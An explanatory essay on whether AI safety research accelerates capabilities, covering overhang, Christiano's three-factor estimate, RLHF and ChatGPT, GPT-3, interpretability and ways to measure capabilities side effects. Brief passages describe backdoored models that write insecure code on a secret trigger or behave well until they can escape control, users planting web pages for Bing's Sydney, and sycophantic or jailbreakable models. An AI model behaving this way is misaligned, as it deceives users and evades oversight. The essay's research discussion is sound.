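The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, developed for aircraft during the war, and drivers raised the record rapidly for two years. But the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again. Fibre-optic cables did catch up after a pause, but technical difficulties had caused that pause. In a follow-up discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, commenters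 considered navies between the world wars, but only the American fleet showed anything similar, and a fleet's tonnage depends mostly on the international situation.

Heninger suggested several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave a field that no longer looks promising, and a ban on AI progress would remove some of the demand that funds better chips. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

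Heninger's explanations are also about bans. When one researcher refuses capabilities work, investors stay and chip-makers keep their customers, so hardware improves as before. His findings are therefore less reassuring about individual refusals than about a general pause, although a single refusal can add only a little to any overhang.

In 2022 a commenter on Sotala's post suggested training a language model to show its working in an internal thought process. From late 2024 OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers did something similar on a large scale, using reinforcement learning to train existing language models to reason at length before answering. The models soon became much better at mathematics and programming. A model can evidently have a lot of unused ability that developers can draw out quickly.

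But if closing an overhang slows later progress, a slowdown should have followed, and none was obvious in 2025 or 2026. Progress might have been even faster if the new methods had arrived later, when more computing power was available. Or their success may have attracted money that paid for further advances, as Conjecture would expect.

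## How much does one researcher's contribution speed up AI?

The harm done by someone's capabilities work depends on its counterfactual effect, which is how much sooner powerful AI arrives than it would have if that person hadn't done the work. This effect may be much smaller than the person's output suggests, because someone else might soon have done the same work. Each extra researcher also adds less than the last, since researchers repeat one another's efforts and compete for the same chips. And much of the progress comes from training larger models with more computing power, which depends on chip factories and investors as well as researchers.

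Suppose a researcher discovers a training method that moves the field forward by two months of normal progress, and others would have found it six months later. AI is then two months ahead of where it would have been, but only for those six months. The only lasting gain is whatever people built, learned or funded in the meantime because they had the method early. If the method also made research 2% faster during those six months, AGI would arrive less than four days sooner. But if nobody else would ever have found the method, AGI would arrive the full two months sooner.

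### Would someone else have done it?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that safety research probably accounts for a small part of total capabilities progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra person working at the same time adds less than the last. He also thought that the more useful a method such as RLHF becomes, the more certain it is that someone would have developed it anyway. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn these conclusions.

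Conjecture called this kind of reasoning dangerous in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. People quickly take up every good idea only when many informed competitors are looking for one. Conjecture pointed out that few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning and that they had faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not have occurred to the others.

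Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting. It said a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on language models, knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* doubted that the idea came from there. The commenter said that people inside AI companies had discussed it many times, that it became popular at about the time models got good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay therefore had almost no effect on timelines. Both sides relied only on recollections and second-hand reports.

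Whether someone else would soon have done the same work is least certain for rare breakthroughs. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. In a discussion about whether AI companies should stop, one participant didn't believe that someone else would have had the idea a month later if Radford hadn't pursued it. A few people may therefore have brought AI forward by months or more while most of their colleagues made hardly any difference. Researchers can't easily know beforehand which group they will belong to.

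Even if someone else would certainly have done the work, that shows only that the harm of doing it is small, as Shah pointed out in the same discussion, so nobody could reasonably use this argument to recommend pure capabilities work. A researcher who relies on it still needs some benefit to weigh against the small harm. The same reasoning also reduces the benefit. If another person would have made the same safety discovery a month later, the researcher can take credit only for making it a month sooner.

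### What does an average researcher add?

In another discussion around that time, Christiano guessed that 10% more people doing capabilities work would speed up progress by perhaps only 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument made without looking at particular cases.

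His first guess implies that, for small changes, each 1% increase in the number of researchers makes progress about 0.3% faster. Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research. One more average researcher then speeds up the field by 0.003%, and a year of that person's work makes every later milestone arrive about 16 minutes sooner. A year of work by someone a hundred times as productive would make them arrive about a day sooner. If the average researcher turns down the job and someone from outside the field who is 90% as productive takes it, the refusal delays AI by only about a minute and a half.

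These minutes apply to the whole world, so they matter more than they seem to. Carlsmith roughly estimated that a year of safety research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a 16-minute delay saves between 240 and 2,400 lives on average. But about 1,800 people die every 16 minutes, and safe superintelligence might have saved some of them. A small counterfactual effect lowers the stakes on both sides, but they are still large compared with what most people can do in a year.

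### The three-factor estimate

A researcher who does safety work with side effects has to compare the harm with the good the work does. A comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, apparently by Christiano, makes this comparison with three numbers:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
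- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

If all safety researchers work for a month, they produce one month of safety progress. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have contributed roughly a share *A* of the field's progress that month, or *A* months of capabilities progress. Their safety work advances capabilities as a side effect by *B* times that amount, or *A* × *B* months. Each of those months does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm is *A* × *B* × *C* times the benefit.

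With his numbers, the harm is 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. He thought this made side effects worth thinking about, but not a major consideration when choosing a project. He thought the real disagreement was about *B*. Other people in the safety community seemed to put it at around 100%, and often closer to ten times that when thinking of "good alignment work".

| How much safety work speeds up capabilities, relative to direct capabilities work (*B*) | Harm as a share of the benefit if *A* = 1% | Harm as a share of the benefit if *A* = 10% |
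|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

If *B* is 1, the side effects of a large safety field cancel out the good it does, though a small field still does much more good than harm. If *B* is 10, even the small field does only as much good as harm. Christiano agreed that side effects would be worth thinking about if *B* is 1 and a major consideration if it is 10.

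He got *C* by guessing what share of the activity that reduces AI risk is safety research. If the share is a tenth, losing a month of all that activity does ten times as much harm as losing a month of safety research. But the calculation treats capabilities research as the only thing that makes AI arrive sooner, although better chips, experience with products and newly trained workers do too. He thought capabilities research contributed less than 30% of the total speedup. Correcting for this reduces every figure in the table by at least two-thirds. In the end, he estimated that side effects cancel about 1% of the value of safety progress.

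None of these numbers comes from a measurement. People who accept Soares's argument about serial time would also choose a much larger *C*. Christiano rejected that argument and complained that Soares had given no real evidence for it. He suspected that most people who call a safety project harmful on balance believe it does nothing for safety. A project that does nothing for safety is a waste of time whatever its side effects, and he thought critics should say so if that was their view.

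He had a second argument against strict avoidance. If researchers give up 30% of the possible safety topics, they crowd into the other 70%, where they get in one another's way. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%. If side effects cancel only a few per cent of the value of safety work, avoiding them this way would lose far more value than it saved. But his argument is about avoiding whole topics. *B* is an average, and some projects will be far above it. If a handful of projects cause most of the speedup, researchers could drop those and lose very little.

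His comment covered only the side effects of safety research. He found it more plausible that safety-minded researchers shouldn't work directly on speeding up capabilities, though he thought Conjecture had overstated that case too. Someone who does only capabilities work has a *B* of 1 by definition and no safety benefit to weigh against it.

Researchers usually have to estimate *B* for their own projects, and Conjecture doubted that they could do it fairly. Capabilities work brings investment, publications and prestige, so people have many incentives to justify it. Any group can also act alone, so the group with the most optimistic estimate may go ahead even if everyone else thinks that estimate is wrong. Conjecture wanted the case for advancing capabilities to be "overwhelming".

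Shah said these incentives didn't match his experience at DeepMind or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic research group. In his view, many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and their friends and colleagues expect them to work on safety. This might lead them to overestimate *B*. Both biases are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether a researcher's colleagues admire or disapprove of capabilities work.

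### Do safety researchers have unusually good ideas?

*B* could be greater than 1 only if a person did more for capabilities by working on safety than by working on capabilities directly. In the discussion where Christiano guessed at the 1% and 3% figures, another participant suggested that safety researchers might have such a large effect because people worried about AGI spend more time than most imagining what it would be like. The participant said they also look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers", the slogan for making networks larger. The participant mentioned Christiano's own early research on human feedback, and suggested that interpretability might later inspire better model designs.

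Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many interesting ideas, but thought most were irrelevant to progress. Capabilities researchers also have plenty of ideas. In his view, the field persistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending money on larger models. He thought that if people concerned about safety had sped up AI at all, it was almost entirely by recognising this sooner than others, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that deliberately to advance capabilities, not as a side effect of safety research.

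His reply is strong as long as progress comes mainly from larger models. It would be weaker if new training methods mattered more, because one person's idea could then be worth as much as a great deal of computing power. Even if he is right, a safety researcher could still do a lot of harm by persuading a company to invest heavily in scaling.

### Do small gains grow over time?

Conjecture also objected that early gains compound, and illustrated this with a graph of exponential progress. Shah denied that exponential growth magnifies a gain. He added that the supposedly small improvement in the graph was enormous, since it removed between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe. To do that, a single project would have to make as much progress as everyone else combined would make in the time removed.

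The mathematics supports Shah. If capability grows exponentially at a rate *k* and someone suddenly multiplies it by *g*, every later milestone arrives sooner by

ln(*g*) / *k*.

A sudden doubling (*g* = 2) brings a milestone forward by ln 2 / *k*, which is one doubling time. If capability doubles every year, a 1% improvement brings AGI about five days closer.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to remind people that compounding exists, and gave an example with money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12.4 billion in ten years. But if the field already receives $100 billion a year, and that also grows by 20% a year, the extra money adds 2% both at the start and ten years later. It puts the field about 40 days ahead on both dates.

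Another commenter suggested that compounding might matter more if growth were faster than exponential. Suppose AI research accelerates itself so much that capability would become infinite in ten years, following the curve 10 / (10 − *t*). The field would need five years to double its current capability. If someone doubles it overnight, five years remain instead of ten, so the gain is again the time everyone else would have needed. This holds whenever the field's speed of progress depends only on its current capability.

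An early gain can still have unusually large effects if it attracts new investors or changes the field's direction, and Conjecture thought some gains had done so. Estimating a project's harm therefore requires predicting how other people will react to it, as well as how much it will improve a model.

### What if everyone reasoned this way?

Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would "quickly add up". Christiano's estimate already includes this, because it covers all safety researchers at once and assumes that none of them worries about side effects. If together they make progress 1% faster, ten years of work finishes about five weeks sooner. If *B* is 1, meaning that they speed up capabilities as much as they would by working on them directly, his other guess of 3% applies and the work finishes about three and a half months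 sooner. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the same people improve safety in ten years.

The objection has more force against people who work directly on capabilities, because there are many more of them. Diminishing returns also mean that a calculation for one person can understate the effect of a large group leaving, since those who remain become harder to replace as others leave. If the relationship behind Christiano's 3% figure held for changes of any size, losing half of all capabilities researchers would slow progress by about 19%, and losing 90% would slow it by about 51%. Multiplying the effect of one departure by the number of departures would give only 16% and 28%. These figures apply his guess to much larger changes than he did.

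That matters to a single researcher only if their choice is connected to other people's. Colleagues might follow their example. Some decision theorists go further and hold that a person should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, even without any influence over them. An early investor in Anthropic accepted this as a fair criticism of his investment, although he thought his critics greatly overstated how much slower AI would have developed without his money. But most capabilities researchers don't share the fear of catastrophe and won't be reasoning about it, so a worried researcher's choice is linked mainly to the choices of other worried researchers.

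### Do the estimates still hold when AI does part of the research?

Christiano made his guesses in 2023, before AI systems did a significant share of AI research. With AI doing much of the work, the number of human researchers no longer shows how much effort goes into safety or capabilities. Each one's share of computing power might be a better measure. If AI systems supplied nine-tenths of the research labour, an average person's 16 minutes might shrink to a minute or two.

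Researchers who make the AI systems better at research, or choose better projects for them, would become more important because they improve the work of every copy. Trammell points out that copies of one model share the same biases, which suggests that a person who thinks differently could also contribute more than their share of the labour.

Faster research also reduces the calendar time a discovery saves. If the field moves four times as fast, an advance that would have taken it two months takes two weeks, so making that advance brings AGI only two weeks nearer. Those two weeks may be more valuable, though, if Christiano is right that later time is worth more.

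Christiano expected *C* to rise as the rest of the world began to respond to AI, because more useful preparation would then depend on the time available. Before the correction for other causes of progress, his original calculation gives a harm of 3% to 30% of the value of safety work if *C* is now 30 instead of 10, and 10% to 100% if it is 100. Anyone who relies on his 2023 conclusion that side effects hardly matter would need current estimates of both *B* and *C*.

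## Has safety research sped up AI in the past?

Most estimates of how much safety research speeds up AI are guesses, so people on both sides of the dispute cite a handful of past cases, nearly all from before 2025. In some, researchers advanced capabilities as a side effect of safety work, while in others, people who worried about safety advanced capabilities on purpose.

### RLHF as a safety project

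People cite RLHF most often as an example of safety research that sped up AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from a safety problem. It is hard to write a formula that scores how well a robot has cleaned a table, and a robot trained on a rough substitute may score well while doing something its owner doesn't want. The researchers instead had people judge an AI system's behaviour.

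A person watches two clips of an AI agent, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first clip is

*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

People should therefore prefer a clip that scores one point more than another about 73% of the time. The agent practises getting high scores from the reward model, so people have to judge only a little of what it does, less than 1% in simulated robotics and Atari games. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

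Christiano wanted to build on RLHF with more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people judge work too hard to judge alone. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. An attempt to use RLHF on language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to continue. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, finished its first such project in 2019.

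Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and said they followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning. The earlier research suggests someone else would eventually have done the same, but the scepticism Christiano remembers suggests it might have taken several years.

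OpenAI's alignment team later applied RLHF to GPT-3 to create InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings for RLHF.

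GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but the contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion. When both models were full size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. RLHF for the full-size model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted.

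RLHF was therefore commercially valuable, but these results don't show that it made GPT-3 more intelligent. The contractors judged how well a model did what customers asked, and a model can get better at that without learning to reason better. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team greatly reduced these losses by mixing GPT-3's original kind of training into RLHF. InstructGPT was also trained to imitate human examples before RLHF began, so comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

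### What did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant. The company started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and released ChatGPT that November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

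That same month, Christiano wrote that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum where Christiano posted this, found the claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

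Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. Anyone could use it for free, it worked as a conversation, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this, because RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot says, including whether it says anything controversial. He thought controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, while Christiano mainly blamed their much weaker underlying models.

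Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough test of how much RLHF improves on imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. The test is rough because text-davinci-002 also relied on human feedback, having learned to imitate answers that people rated highly, and because the two models may have had different training data.

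Bad answers may matter more than average quality to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One commenter guessed that RLHF does relatively little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies care a lot about the bad ones.

Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious for its hostile replies in early 2023, as support for his view. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought the result was commercially unviable. But another commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find. Neither comparison shows how ChatGPT would have done without RLHF.

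### How much sooner will AGI arrive because of it?

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He thought an increase of this size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer if it lasted, and less than one week closer if it was limited to a single year. Overall, he guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

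Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He thought more of this money would go directly towards AGI than is usual for AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that regulation would be harder to achieve with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought AGI four to eight weeks closer. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in that period, but not the top ten.

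They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without help from alignment researchers. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it made AI easier to sell. He wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's team. The one exception he mentioned, Anthropic, had hired many of the same people. OpenAI also listed several InstructGPT researchers among ChatGPT's contributors, so the alignment team influenced the product fairly directly.

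But a company can develop a chatbot without releasing it. Christiano said that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before ChatGPT and used it for research. It deliberately avoided publicity, although it believed demonstrations would have helped it raise money. He thinks critics should object to companies generating hype for their own advantage, not to safety research that makes a product more useful.

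Christiano conceded that the safety benefits of early RLHF were smaller than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, though he still defended it.

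Neither man's 2023 estimate covers the later reasoning models, which companies also trained with reinforcement learning, though often with automatic checks of the answers instead of human ratings. For its early RLHF projects, OpenAI had to build much of the infrastructure for training language models with reinforcement learning. If that work made reasoning models arrive sooner, RLHF has sped up AI more than the estimates imply. But companies had plenty of other reasons to try reinforcement learning, which had already produced programs that beat the best human Go players.

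### GPT-3 as deliberate acceleration

Christiano thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3, which they did deliberately and not as a side effect of safety research. GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters, and it could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. This persuaded other developers that larger models were worth the money. Habryka also guessed that going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased AI investment more than ChatGPT did.

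Some of the same people worked on both RLHF and GPT-3. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF with others. Brown was later the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei was one of its senior authors. Both then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

How much GPT-3 sped up AI depends on what Google would have done without it. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the kind of neural network that GPT-3 uses, and the company could easily afford to train a large one. Christiano noted that Google had originally decided not to scale up language models aggressively. If Google would have changed its mind on its own a year after GPT-3, OpenAI brought large-scale training forward by about a year. It brought AGI forward by less than that if Christiano is right about overhangs.

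GPT-3 was useful for safety research too, since InstructGPT is a version of it. Christiano still did not think safety research was a good reason to build larger models sooner. He advised safety researchers to do whatever works well with existing models, and to prepare to study more capable ones when they became available.

### Has interpretability led to better models?

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks said he could not name a case where interpretability research had made a state-of-the-art model more accurate. In a discussion of Soares's request, one commenter challenged others to name a similar case, and another answered with Hyena, a model design published in 2023.

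The research behind Hyena goes back to induction heads, parts of a language model that Anthropic's interpretability researchers described in 2021 and 2022. If a text mentions Mrs Dalloway and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and predicts "Dalloway" next. This helps a model pick up patterns from its prompt.

Induction heads depend on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of computing power in long texts, so researchers at Stanford looked for an alternative that needed less. They found that existing alternatives did badly on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, and then designed H3 (2022) to do these tasks well. Hyena's designers worked in a similar way, and reported that it matched a transformer's performance while using 20% less computing power for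 training.

Interpretability therefore influenced the two designs, but perhaps not decisively. The researchers also used a recall task that predated the work on induction heads, and they might have found the same weakness with that task alone.

H3 and Hyena did not displace the transformer, so Hendrycks's claim was true when he made it. Later designs make it less certain. Mamba (2023), co-created by one of H3's designers, borrowed from H3, and by 2025 companies such as Nvidia and IBM were releasing models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These were not the most capable models of their time. The companies that train the most capable models publish little about how those models work, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim still holds for them in 2026.

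Christiano thought interpretability was particularly likely to advance capabilities when it revealed something meaningful about what a model is doing. Interpretability may have done little to speed up AI so far partly because it has not yet explained much. If so, researchers who expect it to succeed have little reason to expect its effect on capabilities to stay small.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

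The history of chain-of-thought prompting bears on whether keeping an idea quiet can slow AI down. Conjecture believed that the technique had spread slowly from the people around AI Dungeon, who weren't doing safety research, and that this had greatly slowed AI progress. Its evidence, given in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, was what several unnamed sources had said and a Reddit comment by Gwern.

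A critic asked Conjecture what large gains had come from training models to use chain of thought, since ChatGPT did not seem to depend on it. Conjecture cited PaLM, then Google's most powerful model, and said the technique also made models more useful for research inside companies.

The gains are much easier to see now because reasoning models depend on long chains of thought. If the critic's question implied that the technique would never matter much, the critic was wrong.

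But the early secrecy did not necessarily delay reasoning models by long. Google researchers published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, but OpenAI did not release o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024. Researchers across the field knew about the idea during that time, so developers must also have needed something else, probably better models and an effective way to train them to reason. If the idea had been publicized in 2020, developers would have had even weaker models to use it with.

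### Evaluations, benchmarks and Mechanize

In 2023 ARC Evals, a safety organisation now called METR, tested how well GPT-4 could act on its own before its release. The testers let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and OpenAI described this setup in a public document. A few weeks later a programmer released AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and carry out steps towards a goal. It attracted a lot of attention, though it often got stuck.

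A commenter on Soares's request suggested that reading OpenAI's document had inspired AutoGPT's creators, but cited no statement from them. The commenter understood that many other people were already building similar programs, including with the software toolkit LangChain, and thought ARC Evals had probably made a difference of a few weeks at most.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a difficult one can help developers find out which changes improve a model. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model did far better on FrontierMath than earlier models, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

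Epoch admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them. A company can learn a lot from a good test without training on it, so FrontierMath may have helped OpenAI somewhat. But OpenAI had other difficult tests and could have paid someone else to write another, so the effect on timelines was probably small.

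In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise jobs, and its stated goal is to automate all work. This is capabilities work, which the founders defend by arguing that rapid automation would benefit people. Epoch had received much of its funding from donors concerned about the risks of AI. Critics could reasonably complain that those donors had helped train the founders and build their reputations before they set out to speed up AI. But other companies were already selling similar training environments, so Mechanize's own contribution is hard to estimate.

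### Side effects and deliberate choices

The largest effects people claim for these cases came from decisions to build or release an impressive product, such as OpenAI's decisions to train GPT-3 and to make ChatGPT freely available. A researcher who refuses to take part in such decisions avoids much of the harm and can still do research on RLHF or interpretability.

RLHF is the one case in which safety research may have had large side effects. Christiano's guess of a speedup below 1% from all safety research amounts to less than three weeks over the five and a half years between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. Habryka's figures imply four to eight weeks from RLHF alone, even though safety researchers then made up much less of the field than the tenth Christiano had assumed. If Habryka is right, Christiano's guess was far too low for those years. But if others would have developed RLHF in time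 for ChatGPT anyway, Christiano's guess could easily be high enough.

These cases are not typical of safety research. People remember RLHF because it became part of a product with 100 million users, while nobody cites as examples the many safety papers that capabilities researchers ignored. The average safety project has probably done much less to speed up AI. But the record would also miss cases where a company used a safety result to improve its models without telling anyone. The best-informed witnesses also had positions to defend, since Christiano was justifying several years of his own work and Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF was harmful.

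Habryka said he had warned during those two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano replying that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF, but admitted he might be misremembering. This is a natural argument for any safety researcher to make, but the history of RLHF suggests that it is unreliable, because companies adopted the method quickly once safety researchers had shown it worked.

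## How can a researcher tell whether a project advances capabilities?

Habryka and Christiano argued about RLHF after ChatGPT had come out, but a researcher choosing a project has to guess its effect on capabilities beforehand, or at best from the first results. Some people measure how a method changes a model, or check whether scores on a safety test merely track general ability. Others look at the purpose of the work, the kind of knowledge it produces, or whether it makes AI easier to sell. These approaches often lead to different conclusions about the same project.

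In one project, a researcher looks for a way to make language models state falsehoods less often, and in the other, a researcher builds a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. For example, someone could tamper with a coding assistant's training data so that it writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Hendrycks and Mazeika see backdoored models as small-scale versions of an AI that behaves well until it can escape human control.

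### Testing a model before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores that reflect general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or points won in Atari games. If both go up, the project has a capabilities externality.

Their example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model normally sees so that a person can check them. They compared image-recognition models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the models' ability to detect anomalies. They measured that ability by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher anomaly score than a random normal image. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

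More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, and the relationship was roughly linear. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better image recogniser. But Hendrycks and a co-author pointed out that if this trend continued, even perfect accuracy would give an AUROC of only about 88%, meaning the detector would still misrank almost one in eight pairs of anomalous and normal examples. Doing better requires methods that improve anomaly detection beyond what the trend predicts, and some methods already did this without making models much more accurate.

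Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings *b* extra points of AUROC. If a method adds Δ*s* points of AUROC and Δ*c* points of accuracy, it lifts the model off the line by

Δ*s* − *b*Δ*c*.

If *b* is 0.5, a method that raises AUROC by three points and accuracy by two improves the balance between safety and capabilities by two points. A method that raises AUROC by one point and accuracy by two doesn't improve the balance, whatever its inventor intended. Hendrycks and Mazeika would accept the first method, but they prefer methods for which Δ*c* is close to zero.

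The result depends on what counts as a general capability. Their questionnaire for researchers has a long list:

- prediction, classification and estimating the state of a system
- generating content and compressing data
- efficiency and scalability
- carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness and informativeness
- reasoning, planning and doing research
- optimisation, and supervised or self-supervised learning
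- making sequences of decisions and pursuing open-ended goals
- recursive self-improvement and access to the internet

Hendrycks and his co-author left out specialised applications such as climate modelling. Researchers who fill in the questionnaire also say whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people, which would be a warning sign.

A project to reduce falsehoods may or may not advance capabilities, depending on which of the three parts of truthfulness it improves. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence in them, and honesty means reporting them as they are. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy as a capability and advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

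A project can reduce a model's false answers without raising its accuracy. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, teaching it more facts might cut the wrong answers to 200 and raise the right ones to 800. Teaching it to recognise 100 of the questions it would get wrong, and to say it doesn't know, also cuts the wrong answers to 200, but it still gets only 700 right.

Honesty is harder to separate from capabilities by measurement. A model may represent the right answer internally but give a wrong one because people liked such answers during training. A method that makes the model report what it represents will raise the model's accuracy without teaching it anything new. The two measurements would show a capabilities gain, and the researcher would have to look inside the model to find out what kind it was.

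The backdoor detector passes the test easily because it only inspects a model and leaves its general scores unchanged. But the test doesn't measure what the researcher learned about neural networks while building the detector. With other projects, it can also miss direct effects that the chosen scores don't cover. For example, a method might make training cheaper without changing a model's accuracy.

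### Does the safety score just track capability?

A researcher may not notice that a safety benchmark mostly tests general ability. To look for such benchmarks, *Safetywashing* compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. It combined the results into a single score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

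They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called any correlation below 40% low.

| Safety measure | What a better result means | Correlation with general capability |
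|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Probabilities are close to what turns out to be true | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
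| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

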